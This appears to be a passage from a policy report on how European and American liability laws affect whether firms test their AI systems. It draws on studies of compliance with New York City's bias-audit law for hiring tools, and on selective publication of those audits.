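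Suppose a large retailer faces a €2 million claim over advice its AI agent gave about a heater, and it has a bad test report on file. The family suing has an 80% chance of winning with the report and a 40% chance without it. If hiding the report carried no penalty, the retailer would save €800,000 on average. But if defying a court order to disclose it led to a presumption of a defect that raised the family's chance to 90%, hiding the report would cost the retailer €200,000 more on average than disclosing it.

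A retailer that never tested has no report to withhold. Under the directive, running no tests does not by itself create a presumption that a product is defective, though breaking mandatory safety rules can. The retailer could therefore still save €800,000 by never testing, even though hiding a report no longer saves it that money.

Another presumption reduces the advantage of never testing. It applies if the claimant shows that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If this raised the family's chance of winning a case over the untested agent to 70%, never testing would save only €200,000.

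Ignorance of a defect is also a weak defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. A retailer would struggle to prove that about a fault that a few thousand ordinary questions would have revealed. It also can't escape liability by showing that a later software update introduced the fault if it made or consented to the update. A deployer that lets its model developer update the agent therefore has a reason to retest it after each update.

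#### What the European rules leave out

EU countries must write the directive into national law before claimants can generally rely on it against a private company. Austria's government had not put its bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small businesses.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault caused the system's harmful output. This could have helped a rejected borrower, whose loss falls outside the product rules. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) sees both directives as attempts to help people who struggle to prove what an AI system did.

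Some politicians want to revive the withdrawn liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament's centrist parties were divided over reviving them. For now, a European bank has more reason to keep records of tests for physical dangers than of tests for unfair lending.

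### American laws that reward testing

Some American states have tried to reduce the legal risk a firm takes when it tests its AI. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming. But the law prohibits only certain uses of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. An injured family would sue under other law, where the defence does not apply.

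Under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, a firm had to find and correct a violation and follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk to earn legal protection. Deployers that carried out the required risk management and assessments would also be presumed to have used reasonable care. In 2025 legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026. The original text is a useful model for rewarding repairs, but it doesn't show how firms respond to the reward.

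Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, either side in a discrimination case about an automated hiring system can use the employer's bias testing as evidence. A court may consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Because the applicant's lawyer can also cite a lack of testing, employers have less reason to avoid testing just to keep bad results off the record.

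Other states impose duties without specially rewarding testing. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer still has a reason to test, because it could be liable for discrimination it never noticed, but a bad result might help an applicant's case against it.

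The supplier's tests may also become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated.

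The case gives suppliers a reason to test, because they may owe damages as well as their customers. An employer that relied on Workday's assurances when deploying its tool could still be sued, and a plaintiff who obtained Workday's test results might learn more about the tool than the employer knew.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City offers the most direct evidence of what deployers do with test results. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

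The audit compares outcomes for different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough threshold for possible discrimination, a standard known as the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it. But rejected applicants might then use the published figure in a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

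#### What the students found

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and spend up to 30 minutes looking for each employer's audit and notice (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers then checked the students' findings and gave the employers a chance to correct them.

| Employers | Number examined | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
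| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Wright and colleagues explain why we cannot conclude from these figures that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool was outside the law, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have audited the tool and withheld the result, sent its notice privately, or posted the documents where the students did not find them. They call this uncertainty "null compliance".

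Employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached by other means, including a human decision. Two employers could therefore use the same software when only one of them would need an audit. An employer can also take a tool outside the law by giving its score less weight.

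Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit. The third said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. This is one clear example of avoidance, and regulation is a better explanation for it than liability, because the firm could have been sued for discrimination in other cities too.

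Regulation also best explains why so few audits appeared, because the law had narrow coverage and let employers decide whether it applied to them. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced some of those decisions, but the students' count does not distinguish employers that were afraid from those that had no tool to audit.

#### Audits that nobody published

The evidence that liability influences employers is stronger for those that had already paid for an audit. In a companion study, several audit firms said they had clients whose tools fell under the law but who declined to post the results. Cost cannot explain this, because posting the results of an audit they had already bought is nearly free. The clients may have feared bad publicity as well as lawsuits.

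Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used against them in a discrimination case. The researchers inferred this and did not hear it from lawyers, but the sums involved make it plausible.

The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. Suppose an employer's audit finds a ratio of 0.7, and publishing it would raise the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case from 2% to 15%. Publishing would then cost the employer an average of $650,000, which is more than a full year of fines even if the city were certain to impose them. If the city had only a 5% chance of imposing them, withholding the audit would cost an average of about $27,000.

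The published results fit this explanation. Among 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Selective publication could explain the difference. If half of all tools failed, and every employer with a passing tool published its audit but only one in 20 with a failing tool did, about 95% of published audits would pass.

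One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and removed it before the students began. The employer did not answer the researchers, who note that it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Poor measurement could also explain the missing failures. Wright and colleagues therefore treat their data as consistent with selective publication, not as proof of it.

The threat of federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. Applicants can still bring their own cases, so an employer with a bad ratio may still fear a private lawsuit.

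#### More audits, still incomplete

More audits appeared later, and by September 2024 a public tracker listed reports from 25 companies (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Some of these reports came from software vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything.

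Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report. The gap suggests that the audits cover little of the market, but it does not measure lawbreaking, because tracking software does not always score candidates.

Even a published audit with a good impact ratio may miss a problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for applicants whose sex or race was unknown could often make tools fail the four-fifths rule. In the earlier example, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool advanced none of them. The employer could still publish the ratio of 0.8 without falsifying anything, but the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and their true impact ratio would be 0.67.

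Old results can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results. This may be ordinary website maintenance, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a tool has improved.

#### A weak regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

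Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies had all published audits. In this review, the city checked only employers that had posted something. A careful employer could reasonably have concluded that publishing an audit attracted the city's attention.

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to look for breaches that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the state auditors had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence that breaches were widespread. Rejected applicants can rarely tell whether a tool fell under the law, so by relying on their complaints, DCWP will probably keep missing employers that publish nothing.

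The Comptroller's findings have nevertheless led lawyers to recommend more checking. DLA Piper advises employers to keep organised records of their audits and results, and to consider having outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of existing audits to find and fix gaps. Employers who did both would have one file for regulators and a second, more thorough one that they hoped to keep confidential. Fear of enforcement and lawsuits clearly explains this advice, though law firms also earn money from such reviews. Nobody has counted how many employers follow the advice.

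The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Researchers would learn more about testing if the city also collected every bias audit in one place, including those with bad results, as Wright and colleagues recommend.

### What deployers tell surveys

Surveys cover more industries than New York's hiring law does, but they are weaker evidence of motives. In the survey that Trout and colleagues cite, 60% of business leaders had slowed their use of AI, and those leaders gave errors and malfunctions as their reason. The consequences of mistakes therefore explain their caution better than liability alone does.

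Deloitte found that only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, though it sells advice on AI governance and so gains if companies feel unprepared. The figure is most likely low because firms adopted agents faster than they spent money on controls. If fear of liability were the main influence, more of them should have had those controls.

There appears to be no good survey of how many deployers test a system before launch, only the impressions of underwriters at Lloyd's. A useful survey would record how many realistic cases deployers tried, whether a bad result could have stopped the launch, and whether they tested again after the developer updated the model. It would also need to include firms that abandoned an AI project, because a survey of current users would miss firms that avoided AI.

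No study appears to compare how much deployers test under different liability rules. If some countries are late to adopt Europe's new directive, researchers may be able to compare similar firms on either side of a border, much as they compared petrol stations in Michigan and Illinois. They would need records of testing from before the change, and would have to account for companies that run the same agent in every country and test it once for all of them.
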